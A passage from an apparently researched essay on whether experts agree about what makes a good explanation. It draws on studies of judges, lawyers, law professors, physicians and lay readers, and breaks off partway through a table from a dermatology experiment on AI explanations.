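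All eight judges misread the explanations as facts about the defendant. One, on seeing a counterfactual with fewer missed court dates, said, "I see that he's only got one failure to appear." Several were confused to see one box of changes that made the recommendation stricter next to another that made it more lenient, since the two could not both be true of the same person. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored them because their job was to decide about the actual defendant.

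The first four judges had received only a short tutorial, so the researchers gave the other four a live presentation as well, with examples of how to use the counterfactuals. Nearly all of these judges could explain the idea back correctly, but they reacted to the cases as the first four had. Poor instructions are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the cause. Judges routinely use counterfactuals to assess what a defendant did, for example when they ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully. The explanations instead changed the defendant's past to show how the model behaves, which judges don't normally have to consider. Only one judge came close to using the explanations as intended, saying that a large jump caused by one factor would raise doubts about "the underlying math".

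The judges agreed much less about the tool itself. One never looked at the recommendations in court. Another tended to follow them for consistency when the difference was small, and a third accepted the extreme scores and looked more closely at those in the middle. Given these disagreements, their shared reaction to the counterfactuals is striking, even in such a small group. They agreed mainly on what an explanation should leave out, though several also wanted to know what the charge was when a defendant had one pending.

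European legal experts were more divided about the same type of explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) draws on a questionnaire about a bank's automated refusal of a loan, which nine specialists in law and AI completed, and on six follow-up interviews. The participants judged several explanations against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Some explanations ranked the factors that mattered most, some showed similar applicants who would have received the loan, and some gave if-then rules.

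The specialists agreed on a few things. All of them, including one who said they had "read a paper or two" on the subject, found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. In the questionnaire they preferred an account of the individual decision to a general account of how the model works, although two interviewees wanted both. Most also thought a customer should get the same information whether or not the decision was favourable.

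Participants disagreed about the counterfactual explanations. One liked that customers could use them to check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another said that a counterfactual the customer can't act on doesn't match "my intuition of what an explanation is". Comments on the if-then rules ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible", though only four people saw them. When asked to design their own mix of methods, one participant wanted as much information as possible, even if that made the explanation harder to read, while another recommended using few methods. Nobody in the questionnaire saw a conflict of interest between the bank and its customer over explanations, but in the interviews one participant saw "conflicts in many dimensions".

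Some of these differences come from different ideas of what the explanation is for. One participant thought the counterfactuals would be great for making a customer happy, because they show how to qualify for a loan next time, but useless for finding out whether the bank had discriminated. A customer who wants to contest the refusal needs to know whether the bank's reasons were lawful, and participants in two of the interviews argued strongly for adding such a justification. Other comments included the views that explanations are for understanding causes, not for establishing lawfulness, and that an efficient complaints procedure matters more than whether anyone understands the rules.

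The law leaves room for all of these views. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, but the right to an explanation appears only in a recital, a passage that introduces the law and guides its interpretation. State and colleagues note that neither the regulation nor the official guidelines specify the content or form of either right. If a developer asked lawyers for a "legally adequate" explanation, the lawyers would have to choose its purpose before they could judge any draft.

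Lawyers seem to find it easier to agree that something isn't a reason at all. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, studied a model that predicts from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Two techniques, MaRC and ISR, picked out the text that drove the prediction. For the same ten cases, a legal expert marked the passages that supported the outcome. A second expert then read only the selected text and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one.

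ISR's selections failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long passages that told the story in order. The second expert found these far more sufficient, although they contained less text than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183).

MaRC was the best of the methods tested by the usual technical measures. The model's prediction held up relatively well when it was given only the fragments MaRC selected, and weakened when they were removed. So the fragments may have fairly reflected what the model used, even though a lawyer would not recognise them as reasons. The disagreement in the paper's title is between lawyers and techniques, not among lawyers.

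Namazov and colleagues have some evidence on how far lawyers agree with each other. In earlier trials, a group of legal experts judged whether single pieces of extracted text supported the outcome. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for MaRC's pieces and 0.53 for ISR's, much higher than anything the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues achieved. But the lawyers had first worked through twelve pilot decisions, discussed their disagreements and rewritten the guidelines several times. They were also mostly rejecting meaningless text, since a majority judged that only 21 of the 329 pieces gave any support. Only one expert chose passages for each case in the main study, so we don't know whether two lawyers would have chosen the same ones.

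### Sixteen law professors choose between answers

The strongest evidence that legal experts share a standard comes from Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. It concerns explanations of a subject, not of a model's prediction. Sixteen professors from fourteen American law schools, all of whom taught contract law from the same casebook, submitted questions that first-year students ask after class. The researchers selected 40, ten of each of four types:

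- summaries of a case or statute, such as the facts of a dispute over a roofing contract
- explanations of doctrine, such as when an offer becomes irrevocable
- hypotheticals, such as whether someone can withdraw a $10,000 prize for a swimming race when the swimmers are halfway
- policy questions, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages

Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The professors were asked to be concise, spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and avoid research if possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to aim for about 90 words, the average length of the sample answers the professors had submitted with their questions.

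The professors wrote the questions and the human answers, and also served as the judges. They saw pairs of unlabelled answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie. They made 2,918 comparisons, some between answers from the two AI systems.

The AI answers won about 75% of their comparisons with professors' answers. All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. The result hardly varied by type of question. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the two AI systems.

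The judges could also flag an answer as so poor that it would harm a student's learning. On average, 12.1% of the judges who read a professor's answer flagged it, compared with 3.5% for the AI answers. For one professor the figure was nearly 40%. Some of these answers presumably contained mistakes made in haste. But whenever a professor's answer was flagged, one professor had thought it fit to give a student and another thought it would do harm, which one wouldn't expect if the profession had a settled standard.

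Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors who acted as judges applied a common standard. They looked at comparisons between Gemini's answer and a professor's that at least two judges had seen, and calculated how often two judges chose the same answer. Average agreement was about 0.77 for policy questions, 0.68 for cases and statutes, and 0.65 for both doctrine and hypotheticals. They compared these figures with a lower bound, which they describe as the agreement to expect if the judges shared a preference for AI but otherwise followed their own tastes. Agreement was generally well above this bound.

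The bound is |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of judges who chose the AI answer. Suppose two professors each choose the AI answer in 75 of 100 comparisons. They disagree most if they never prefer the human answer in the same comparison. They then disagree in 25 + 25 = 50 comparisons and agree in the other 50, which matches the formula's result of |1 − 2 × 0.75| = 0.5.

But that is the lowest agreement possible, and private taste wouldn't normally produce it, because two professors with unrelated tastes would sometimes pick the same human answer by coincidence. If each chose the AI answer 75% of the time, independently of the other, both would choose it in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of comparisons and both would reject it in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. They would therefore agree 62.5% of the time without sharing any standard beyond a general preference for AI answers.

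A worse problem is that agreement can never fall below the bound. If six judges split three against three, 6 of the 15 possible pairs agree, so agreement is 0.4, while the bound is 0. If all six choose the same answer, agreement and the bound are both 1. Exceeding the bound is therefore not evidence of a shared standard, since an evenly split panel exceeds it by 0.4 and a unanimous panel only equals it.

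Chance agreement of 62.5% is a better baseline, and it allows a rough estimate of kappa:

| Type of question | Observed agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Case or statute | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Doctrine | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Hypotheticals | 0.65 | 0.07 |

These values are approximate because they assume that every professor chose the AI answer 75% of the time for every type of question. Even so, for three of the four types, knowing one professor's choice would have helped little in predicting another's, beyond the general tendency to prefer the AI answer.

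Policy questions are the exception, which is surprising because they have no single correct answer and so seem the most likely to divide professors. Perhaps the answers differed more in quality, which would make the better one easier to spot. The exception could also be an accident of which questions the researchers selected, since there were only ten of each type.

Salinas and colleagues have better evidence for a shared standard than the bound. All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers overall without knowing which ones came from AI, so they must have been responding to something those answers had in common. Calculating kappa removes this shared preference as chance agreement, although it is arguably the most important agreement in the study. Judges were also more likely to choose a professor's answer over an AI answer when the other judges rated that professor highly. The professors'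 success rates ranged from 3% to 51%, which wouldn't have happened if the judges had chosen at random.

When an LLM judge, Llama-4 Maverick, was instructed to weigh accuracy, clarity and usefulness to students, it matched the professors' majority choice about as often as the professor who agreed most with the rest did. So the professors seem to share a standard to some extent. It is enough to separate typical AI answers from typical answers that people wrote in a hurry, but it is much less reliable for choosing the better of two particular answers.

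The sixteen professors may also agree with each other more than law professors in general do. All of them use the same casebook, 15 have tenure, and they were the only ones who accepted out of 60 people invited.

### Do professors who choose the same answer want the same contents?

The professors' choices are only indirect evidence of what an answer should contain, which is what someone writing a specification needs to know. Like clinicians judging whole responses, professors can agree on a choice but disagree about content. One professor might pick an explanation of promissory estoppel because it names the elements that a plaintiff must prove, and another because it gives an example. The researchers told the professors to consider clarity, accuracy and usefulness but to go with their overall judgment, and encouraged them to comment only sparingly.

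To try to work out what the judges were responding to, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer's text and tested which ones predicted the winner, holding the others constant. Only length clearly helped. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had almost twice the odds of winning.

The two features that clearly hurt were a standard readability score, which rises when words and sentences are short, and a measure of teaching support based on question marks and on phrases that guide a student through a problem. The remaining features, including references to legal authority, nuanced reasoning and a confident tone, made no detectable difference.

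The correlations more likely reflect crude measures than a preference among the professors for explanations that are longer, harder to read and less like teaching. Such a preference would contradict Scalia and Garner, who put clarity first and recommended brevity, and probably also what most professors would say if asked. An accurate answer about contract law needs words like "consideration" and "unenforceable", which lower its readability score, and a longer answer has room for an exception or a second example. The correlations also can't show whether making the same answer longer would have made the professors like it more.

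The AI answers won more often than length and the other six features predicted, which suggests that the professors also cared about content that the features didn't measure. It's unclear what that content was, so a model trained on the professors' choices might learn to give more complete answers or, as with the physicians' overall scores in the study by Bologna and colleagues, just longer ones.

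The design also made agreement relatively easy. The professors wrote quickly and without research, while the AI systems produced fluent answers from broad knowledge. People with different ideas about teaching can agree that a thin answer is worse than a full one. A developer usually has to choose between two competent answers, such as one that starts with the rule and one that starts with the student's misunderstanding. The judges also compared Gemini with NotebookLM, and chose Gemini about 60% of the time. Their agreement on those pairs would be more informative for a developer, but the analysis of agreement covers only pairs in which one answer came from a professor.

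### Experts on empathic communication

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined agreement on contents directly by asking experts many narrow questions about the same text. It used 200 text conversations in which one speaker described a personal problem and the other offered support. Three experts rated each conversation on one of four published or newly designed sets of questions, with 21 questions in total. The study is about support, not explanation in the strict sense, but a communication norm for explanations would also cover some of its questions, such as whether the response gives advice and whether it is easy to understand.

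The median weighted kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58. Agreement varied greatly from one question to another, as this selection shows:

| What the experts judged | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| How much practical advice the response gives | 0.77 |
| Whether it explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| How far the supporter shifts the focus to themselves | 0.70 |
| How far the supporter validates the person's emotions | 0.39 |
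| Whether it communicates an understanding of the person's experience | 0.29 |
| Whether it is easy to understand and the language seems accurate | 0.28 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that experts agree when they rate something visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Whether a response shows understanding depends more on the rater's view of what the supporter meant and how the other person felt. The physicians in CQA-EVAL had a similar difficulty with risks.

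The low figure for ease of understanding poses the biggest problem for communication norms, because nearly everyone agrees that an explanation should be easy to understand. The figure may be misleading, though, since kappa tends to be low when most cases are alike, and almost all the messages may have been easy to read. The question also combines clarity and grammar, so one expert could mark down a clear message for odd grammar and another could let it pass.

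The wording of a question also seems to matter. The experts' median kappa was 0.65 when they judged how far a response would make someone feel validated, but 0.39 when they judged how far the supporter validated the person's emotions. The two questions were asked about different conversations, so wording may not be the only cause. In the first set of questions, where agreement was higher, the experts' answers to eight of the nine questions, including those on feeling understood, validated and accepted, overlapped so much that they probably reflected one general impression.

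These experts agreed far more than the psychiatrists did, even though they had little or no training on the questions and the psychiatrists had been through calibration. One reason may be that the responses they judged varied more in quality. They found some of the responses in the 200 conversations dismissive, while the psychiatrists were comparing chatbot responses that mostly scored around 4 out of 5. Experts can appear to agree more when quality varies widely than when every answer is fairly good. As models improve, developers will increasingly be asking experts to compare answers that are all fairly good.

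In one set of conversations, the people seeking support also rated the responses they received. Crowdworkers with no particular expertise came closer to these ratings than the experts did on six of the nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and support-seekers may simply both have rated generously. Still, the experts agreed fairly well with one another about whether a response would make someone feel understood, and much less with the people who received it.

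## Why do experts disagree about the same explanation?

Suppose two physicians read the same chatbot answer about starting a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. One gives it 6 out of 7 and the other gives it 3. The second physician might score all answers more strictly, or might object to something in this one. One of them might have been tired, and would score it differently next week. If they were asked only whether the answer was "appropriate", they might have understood that word differently. They might have pictured different patients, since nobody told them whether the reader was an anxious 45-year-old or a retired nurse. Or they might disagree about how much to tell a patient about rare side effects.

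Experts may disagree about an explanation because they lack context, because the criteria are unclear, or because they hold different, defensible views of good practice. Only the third is clearly a disagreement about a communication norm. The first two are reducible, because they shrink when someone supplies the context or rewrites the criterion. The third is principled disagreement, which remains after those fixes. A developer who confuses the two types may spend months rewriting a rubric when the experts differ about what patients should hear, or may conclude that two physicians hold opposing views of good practice when they had pictured different patients.

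### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman divide unwanted variation in professional judgments into three kinds. Their example is two judges who each sentence the same ten defendants.

- Level noise is a difference in averages, as when one judge gives longer sentences overall.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how the judges react to particular cases. A generally lenient judge may be harsh towards repeat offenders, so the two judges would rank the ten cases differently.
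- Occasion noise is a difference between one judge's decisions on different days, for example because the judge is tired or in a hurry.

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer specialists, give the book's formula for combining them:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise here includes occasion noise. If level noise is 3 points and pattern noise is 4, total noise is 5, so removing every difference in strictness would only reduce it to 4.

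The word "noise" suits disagreement about explanations less well than it suits criminal sentencing, where a defendant's punishment shouldn't depend on who the judge is. Sibony and Sunstein themselves write that pattern noise reflects people's values, preferences and tastes, so a principled disagreement about explanations would show up as pattern noise, mixed in with misreadings and bad days.

### Three raters and four answers

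An invented example shows how to tell whether experts' scores differ because some experts are stricter or because they rank the answers differently. Three physicians, Dana, Eli and Fay, score four answers about statins on a scale of 1 to 7. Each answer is longer than the one before and covers more side effects.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 |
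| Eli | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Fay | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |

Subtracting each physician's mean from that physician's scores gives:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Eli | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Fay | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Dana and Eli differ by two points on every answer, but subtracting each rater's mean makes their rows identical, so they differed only in strictness. Fay's preference for the shorter answers remains after the subtraction. Comparing only averages would have revealed the difference between Dana and Eli but missed Fay's preference, because Fay's average is exactly in the middle.

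The same scores also illustrate how researchers divide variation by source. The squared distances of the twelve scores from their mean of 4.5 add up to 23. Of that total, 8 comes from differences in the physicians' strictness, 3 from differences between the answers' average scores, and 12 from the physicians ranking the answers differently.

Subtracting each rater's mean works here because everyone scored the same answers. If Eli had scored a worse batch than Dana, Eli's low average might have been fair. Raters therefore need to score some of the same answers, so that a statistical model can separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the answers.

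With enough overlap, the correction can change which AI system looks best. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed the scores that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers. Its statistical model estimates the quality of the summaries together with each rater's strictness and any tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. T5 had the best raw scores among the AI models, but after the correction, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had looked weaker partly because strict raters had scored it.

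The correction can also remove evidence of a communication norm, which may show up as a low average on one criterion. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrist C insisted on an explicit AI disclaimer and so gave almost every response the same low score for boundaries and disclaimers. If a researcher subtracted C's mean on that factor, nearly all of C's scores would be close to zero, and the data would no longer show C's rule, as if it were mere strictness.

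### What explains the verdicts in HealthBench?

In the largest study of these causes, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers. Each judgment was a yes or no on whether one response in one conversation met one criterion. The judgments covered 34 criteria and 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion, 94.1% of which were judged by exactly two physicians.

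The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they passed 77% of responses overall, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is only "fair" agreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in the verdicts comes from who the physician was and which criterion applied:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
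| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Judging by the square roots of these variances, a typical physician's pass rate differed from the average by about 7 percentage points, and a typical criterion's by about 17. So physicians differed modestly in general strictness, while some criteria were much easier to meet than others.

Knowing the criterion helps to predict whether a response will pass, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether two physicians disagreed, depending on the method. Across seven groups of criteria, disagreement ranged from 19.2% for hedging to 30.0% for seeking more context from the user. The low figure for hedging is consistent with the clinicians' broad agreement elsewhere that an explanation should convey uncertainty.

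Most other explanations for the disagreement also failed. No pair of medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Criteria that call for a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. Features such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion predicted disagreement only a little better than guessing, and a language model's numerical representation of the whole text did no better than guessing.

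Physicians disagreed more about borderline responses. They disagreed in 1.9% of cases where at least 94% of verdicts were favourable, compared with 38.5% where fewer than half were. In the curve that Borgohain and Mariathas fitted, disagreement falls again for clearly bad responses. Part of this pattern is automatic because they measured quality and disagreement with the same verdicts, so a response that everyone passes can't show any disagreement. When they left out the verdict in question to reduce this problem, quality still mattered, but it explained only about 3% of the variation.

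### Why the remaining 81.8% isn't all noise

Borgohain and Mariathas go too far in interpreting the 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise, because their statistical model has no term for the individual case. If one response tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians may agree that the first meets the criterion and the second fails it. The model would still count the difference between those verdicts as residual variance.

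Dana and Eli's scores show how large this effect can be. Without Fay's scores, the squared distances from the mean add up to 18, and strictness accounts for 8 of that. The other 10 comes from differences between the answers, and the two physicians agree about those differences. An analysis with no term for the answer would leave that 10, or 56% of the total, unexplained.

HealthBench's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance in physicians' verdicts comes from differences between the responses they judged. With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance among physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree. Pairs disagree about 22% of the time, so this variance is about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, which leaves 0.07 for differences between cases. The criterion explains at most 0.03 of this. Therefore at least 0.04, more than a quarter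 of the variance the criterion doesn't explain, reflects differences between responses that the physicians broadly agreed about.

The rest has several causes that nobody can yet separate, because no physician judged the same case twice. Some of it must be occasion noise, meaning that the same physician would judge the same case differently at another time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the leftover variance, but this is a guess. The remainder would include misread criteria, physicians picturing different patients, and principled disagreement about what a good answer contains. The 81.8% figure doesn't show how common any of these are.

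### Why personal differences looked larger among the psychiatrists

The 2.4% share for the physician conflicts less than it seems to with the findings on psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, where you could almost predict the score for disclaimers from knowing that C was the rater.

One reason is that the percentage of variance due to the rater depends on how much everything else varies. The psychiatrists' mean scores had a standard deviation of 0.29, or about 7% of the distance from 1 to 5. The physicians' pass rates also had a standard deviation of about 7% of their scale. So psychiatrists differed from one another in strictness about as much as physicians did, as far as such different scales can be compared. But a yes-or-no verdict is always at one end of its scale, which makes the total variance large and the physician's share of it small. The psychiatrists' scores mostly clustered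 around 4, so the same difference in strictness accounts for a larger share of the variance.

The 2.4% also comes from giving each physician a single strictness figure for all criteria, which hides rules like C's. C was much stricter than A about disclaimers but more lenient about harm, and such differences partly cancel out in a single figure. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a separate standard for each criterion, these standards accounted for about 8% of the total, over half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. Personal standards on particular criteria, which would include a rule like C's, therefore mattered about three times as much as general strictness.

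The tasks also differed. HealthBench used criteria that physicians had chosen by consensus, so they had settled some disagreements about what mattered before grading began. The psychiatrists scored broad qualities on five-point scales, and their disagreement over whether an AI must always identify itself directly affected the scores.

Finally, C was one of three people who scored everything, so C's rule affected a third of the data and was easy to see. In HealthBench, a physician with an equally unusual rule would be one of 186 and would usually share each case with just one colleague. The larger study therefore gives a better estimate of how much physicians differ in general, but it is easier to see how a particular expert scores in the smaller one.

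### Missing context and imagined readers

HealthBench also offers evidence about which disputes are reducible. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Reducible uncertainty means that the prompt lacks context or has ambiguous wording. Irreducible uncertainty means that the medicine itself is unclear. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases with these labels:

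| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases in dispute |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06) when a case involved reducible uncertainty, which more information from the user could resolve. Medical uncertainty, where the science itself is unsettled, made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01). One plausible explanation is that physicians can agree that the evidence is mixed and that the user should be told. But if the user hasn't said whether she is pregnant, one physician may judge the response as advice to a typical adult, while another may think first of the risk to a fetus.

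However, these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Nobody added the missing facts to the same prompts and had physicians judge them again, so we can't tell from this comparison how many disagreements those facts would have resolved. Vague prompts may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues that when rating a response, B had to picture who was receiving it, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." The psychiatrists couldn't see the user's age, history or support at home, and a response that suits one patient could harm another.

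Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested whether describing the user helps. For vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", they wrote follow-up questions and answers that gave details such as the user's high blood pressure, the user's expertise, the purpose of the question and how long the answer should be. Raters from an online recruitment service, who weren't selected as experts, then compared pairs of answers with or without this context.

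Agreement among raters started at 66% to 71% for three pairs of models. When only the raters received the context, agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points for each pair, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models received the context too, agreement rose by 3 to 9 points, and only the largest increase was significant. A two-to-one split among three raters scores 67% on this measure, so such splits were common before and after the context was added.

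Context helped more when it gave raters something definite to check. When one answer met more of the user's stated needs, agreement was between 77% and 83%. Raters with context also justified their choices more often by content and less often by style, tone or length. Malaviya and colleagues' results suggest that raters who don't know what the user needs tend to judge answers by how they read, which is a problem for anyone using those ratings to write communication norms.

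Extra context can also increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, using a tool that measured each person's uncertainty separately from the differences between people. Context reduced uncertainty by 21.4% and 25.7% in the two tasks for the tenth of items where people had been least sure. But when Chen and Zhang added context to every item, disagreement rose by 2.06% for the words and 3.54% for the comments. Perhaps people who had given middling ratings because they were unsure now felt able to take sides.

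### How to tell reducible from principled disagreement

These findings suggest an order for investigating a disputed answer. A developer could start with the easiest check, which is to have the raters score some items again a few weeks later, mixed in with new ones. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, describe a study in which surgeons considered the same 19 test cases at different times. In 12 of the cases, at least 20% of the surgeons' answers changed.

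Inconsistency on that scale could explain much of the disagreement between experts. If two physicians share a view but each departs from it at random equally often, they will disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with their own earlier verdicts. If physicians in HealthBench would reverse about 22% of their verdicts on a second reading, that alone would be enough to explain the 22.5% of cases in dispute, but nobody knows whether they would. Developers should therefore compare how often raters disagree with each other and how often they reverse their own verdicts, and look for principled disagreement only where the first rate is clearly higher.

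For the disputes that remain, the developer can supply the missing context. Dana and Fay could score the four statin answers again after learning that the reader is 58, has already had a heart attack and has asked for a short answer. If their rankings then match, they had pictured different patients. Chen and Zhang's results are a reason to add context only for items where raters say they are unsure, and to check whether it helped.

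The developer can then revise the criterion. Sibony and Sunstein recommend breaking an overall judgment into several narrower ones, so "explains side effects appropriately" might become "mentions muscle pain" and "says how common muscle pain is". Raters could then agree on what the answer contains but still disagree on what it should contain, as with the psychiatrists' disclaimers, so the developer needs to ask them separately what it should contain. In HealthBench, the criterion explained little of the disagreement, which suggests that better wording has limited effect. But physicians had already selected those criteria by consensus, so rewording might help more with a developer's first draft.

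Discussion comes late because it takes the most effort and can change people's minds for bad reasons. Wahid and colleagues suggest that members of medical panels record their recommendations independently before they talk. The raters can then explain their scores and learn, for example, that one of them overlooked a sentence. Chen and Zhang had groups discuss disputed items and turned the results into new guidelines. Among the 10% of items with the most disagreement, these guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the words and 11.2% for the comments, so much of it remained.

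Any disagreement that remains may be principled. This is more likely if the raters' stated reasons predict how they score answers they haven't seen yet. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts describe their approach before they start scoring, which would make this test possible. Suppose Fay says in advance that long lists of rare side effects scare patients away from drugs they need, then marks down such lists in new answers about other drugs. That is much better evidence of a real view than an explanation Fay gives after scoring.

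Even a disagreement that survives discussion may not be principled. Fay may be defending an earlier score out of pride, or the group may have talked too briefly or never asked the right question. (Agreement after discussion doesn't prove the opposite, because raters can give in to pressure.) A disagreement can also survive because none of the experts has the relevant facts. Fay's view depends on the prediction that long lists lead some patients to refuse statins, which Dana may doubt. The psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers may partly depend on whether reminding isolated users that they are talking to an AI leads them to seek help or to close the chat. Experts can argue about such predictions indefinitely, but evidence about patients and users could settle them. If Dana accepted Fay's prediction and still thought patients had a right to the full list, the disagreement would be principled.

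## Can tests on readers settle what experts cannot?

A developer could check Fay's prediction about long lists of side effects by giving some patients an answer about statins with the full list and others an answer with a short list, then measuring what each group understood and decided. This is a reader test, which measures how an explanation affects its audience.

Readers' test results depend less than expert ratings do on which experts the developer happened to recruit. But an explanation has several effects on readers, and a version that improves one can worsen another.

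### Liking, understanding, deciding and relying

Researchers have measured at least four effects:

- **Liking** is whether readers find the explanation clear, satisfying or helpful. It includes the feeling of having understood.
- **Understanding** is whether they can correctly answer questions about the content.
- **Decision accuracy** is whether they reach the right conclusion after reading, such as the right diagnosis.
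- **Justified reliance** is whether they follow the AI when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong.

Reliance is the hardest to define. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, defines it as moving from one's first estimate towards the AI's, and counts it as appropriate if the AI's estimate was closer to the truth. Suppose a sonographer thinks a fetus is 24 weeks old, sees that the AI estimates 21, and changes the answer to 22. The reliance was appropriate if the true age is 20 weeks, but the sonographer over-relied if it is 25. Sticking to 24 when the true age was 20 would have been under-reliance.

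The measure ignores whether the sonographer had any reason to trust the AI in that case. Someone who blindly follows an AI that is the better judge 90% of the time will be counted as relying on it appropriately 90% of the time, so it helps to look separately at the cases where the AI was worse.

How much readers like an explanation is the easiest effect to measure, but it can be a poor guide to the explanation's other effects. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people were as satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful, as with explanations they could act on. But they performed no better with the placebic explanations than with none. People were also more satisfied when they had done well, whichever explanation they got, so their satisfaction partly reflected their performance.

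Readers can be less satisfied with a more effective explanation. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared ways to explain a model's predictions about business processes. Counterfactual explanations improved people's performance but received the lowest satisfaction ratings, 3.41 and 3.19 in two groups, against 3.80 and 3.61 for if-then rules. So some European legal experts' dislike of counterfactuals doesn't prove that counterfactuals don't work. The American judges' reaction is stronger evidence against them, because the judges misread the counterfactuals.

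Readers' sense of how well they understand a text can also differ from how well they do on a test. In *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people without legal training read one Chinese court judgment as a PDF and another with an AI reading tool that summarised the case and linked each point to the source. With the tool, their self-reported understanding rose from 3.95 to 5.45 out of 7. Their scores on a comprehension test rose from 7.75 to 8.81 out of 10, but that increase could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.11 to 2.24). The study was too small to rule out a real improvement in comprehension, but it does show that a developer who relied on readers' own ratings would have declared success before the test scores supported it.

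People do sometimes prefer the explanations that help them perform better. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the explanations that people rated as more helpful for finding a route also led to shorter routes. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), readers of GPT-4's summaries of US Supreme Court opinions identified the outcome more often than readers of summaries by human experts, and also considered the GPT-4 summaries clearer. Perhaps people judge directions well because they can picture following them, whereas a reader of a medical explanation may never find out that it misled them. Before using ratings in place of a test, a developer would need to check that the two agree for that kind of explanation.

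### Skin lesions, physicians and lay people

The largest recent experiment on these differences concerns skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, and *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, gives the details. The experiment used explanations of a model's own prediction, but the most interesting kind was ordinary prose like a chatbot's.

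In the first study, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph twice, once with an AI's help and once without. The AI was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some saw nothing else. Depending on their group, the rest also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a prose explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

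Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
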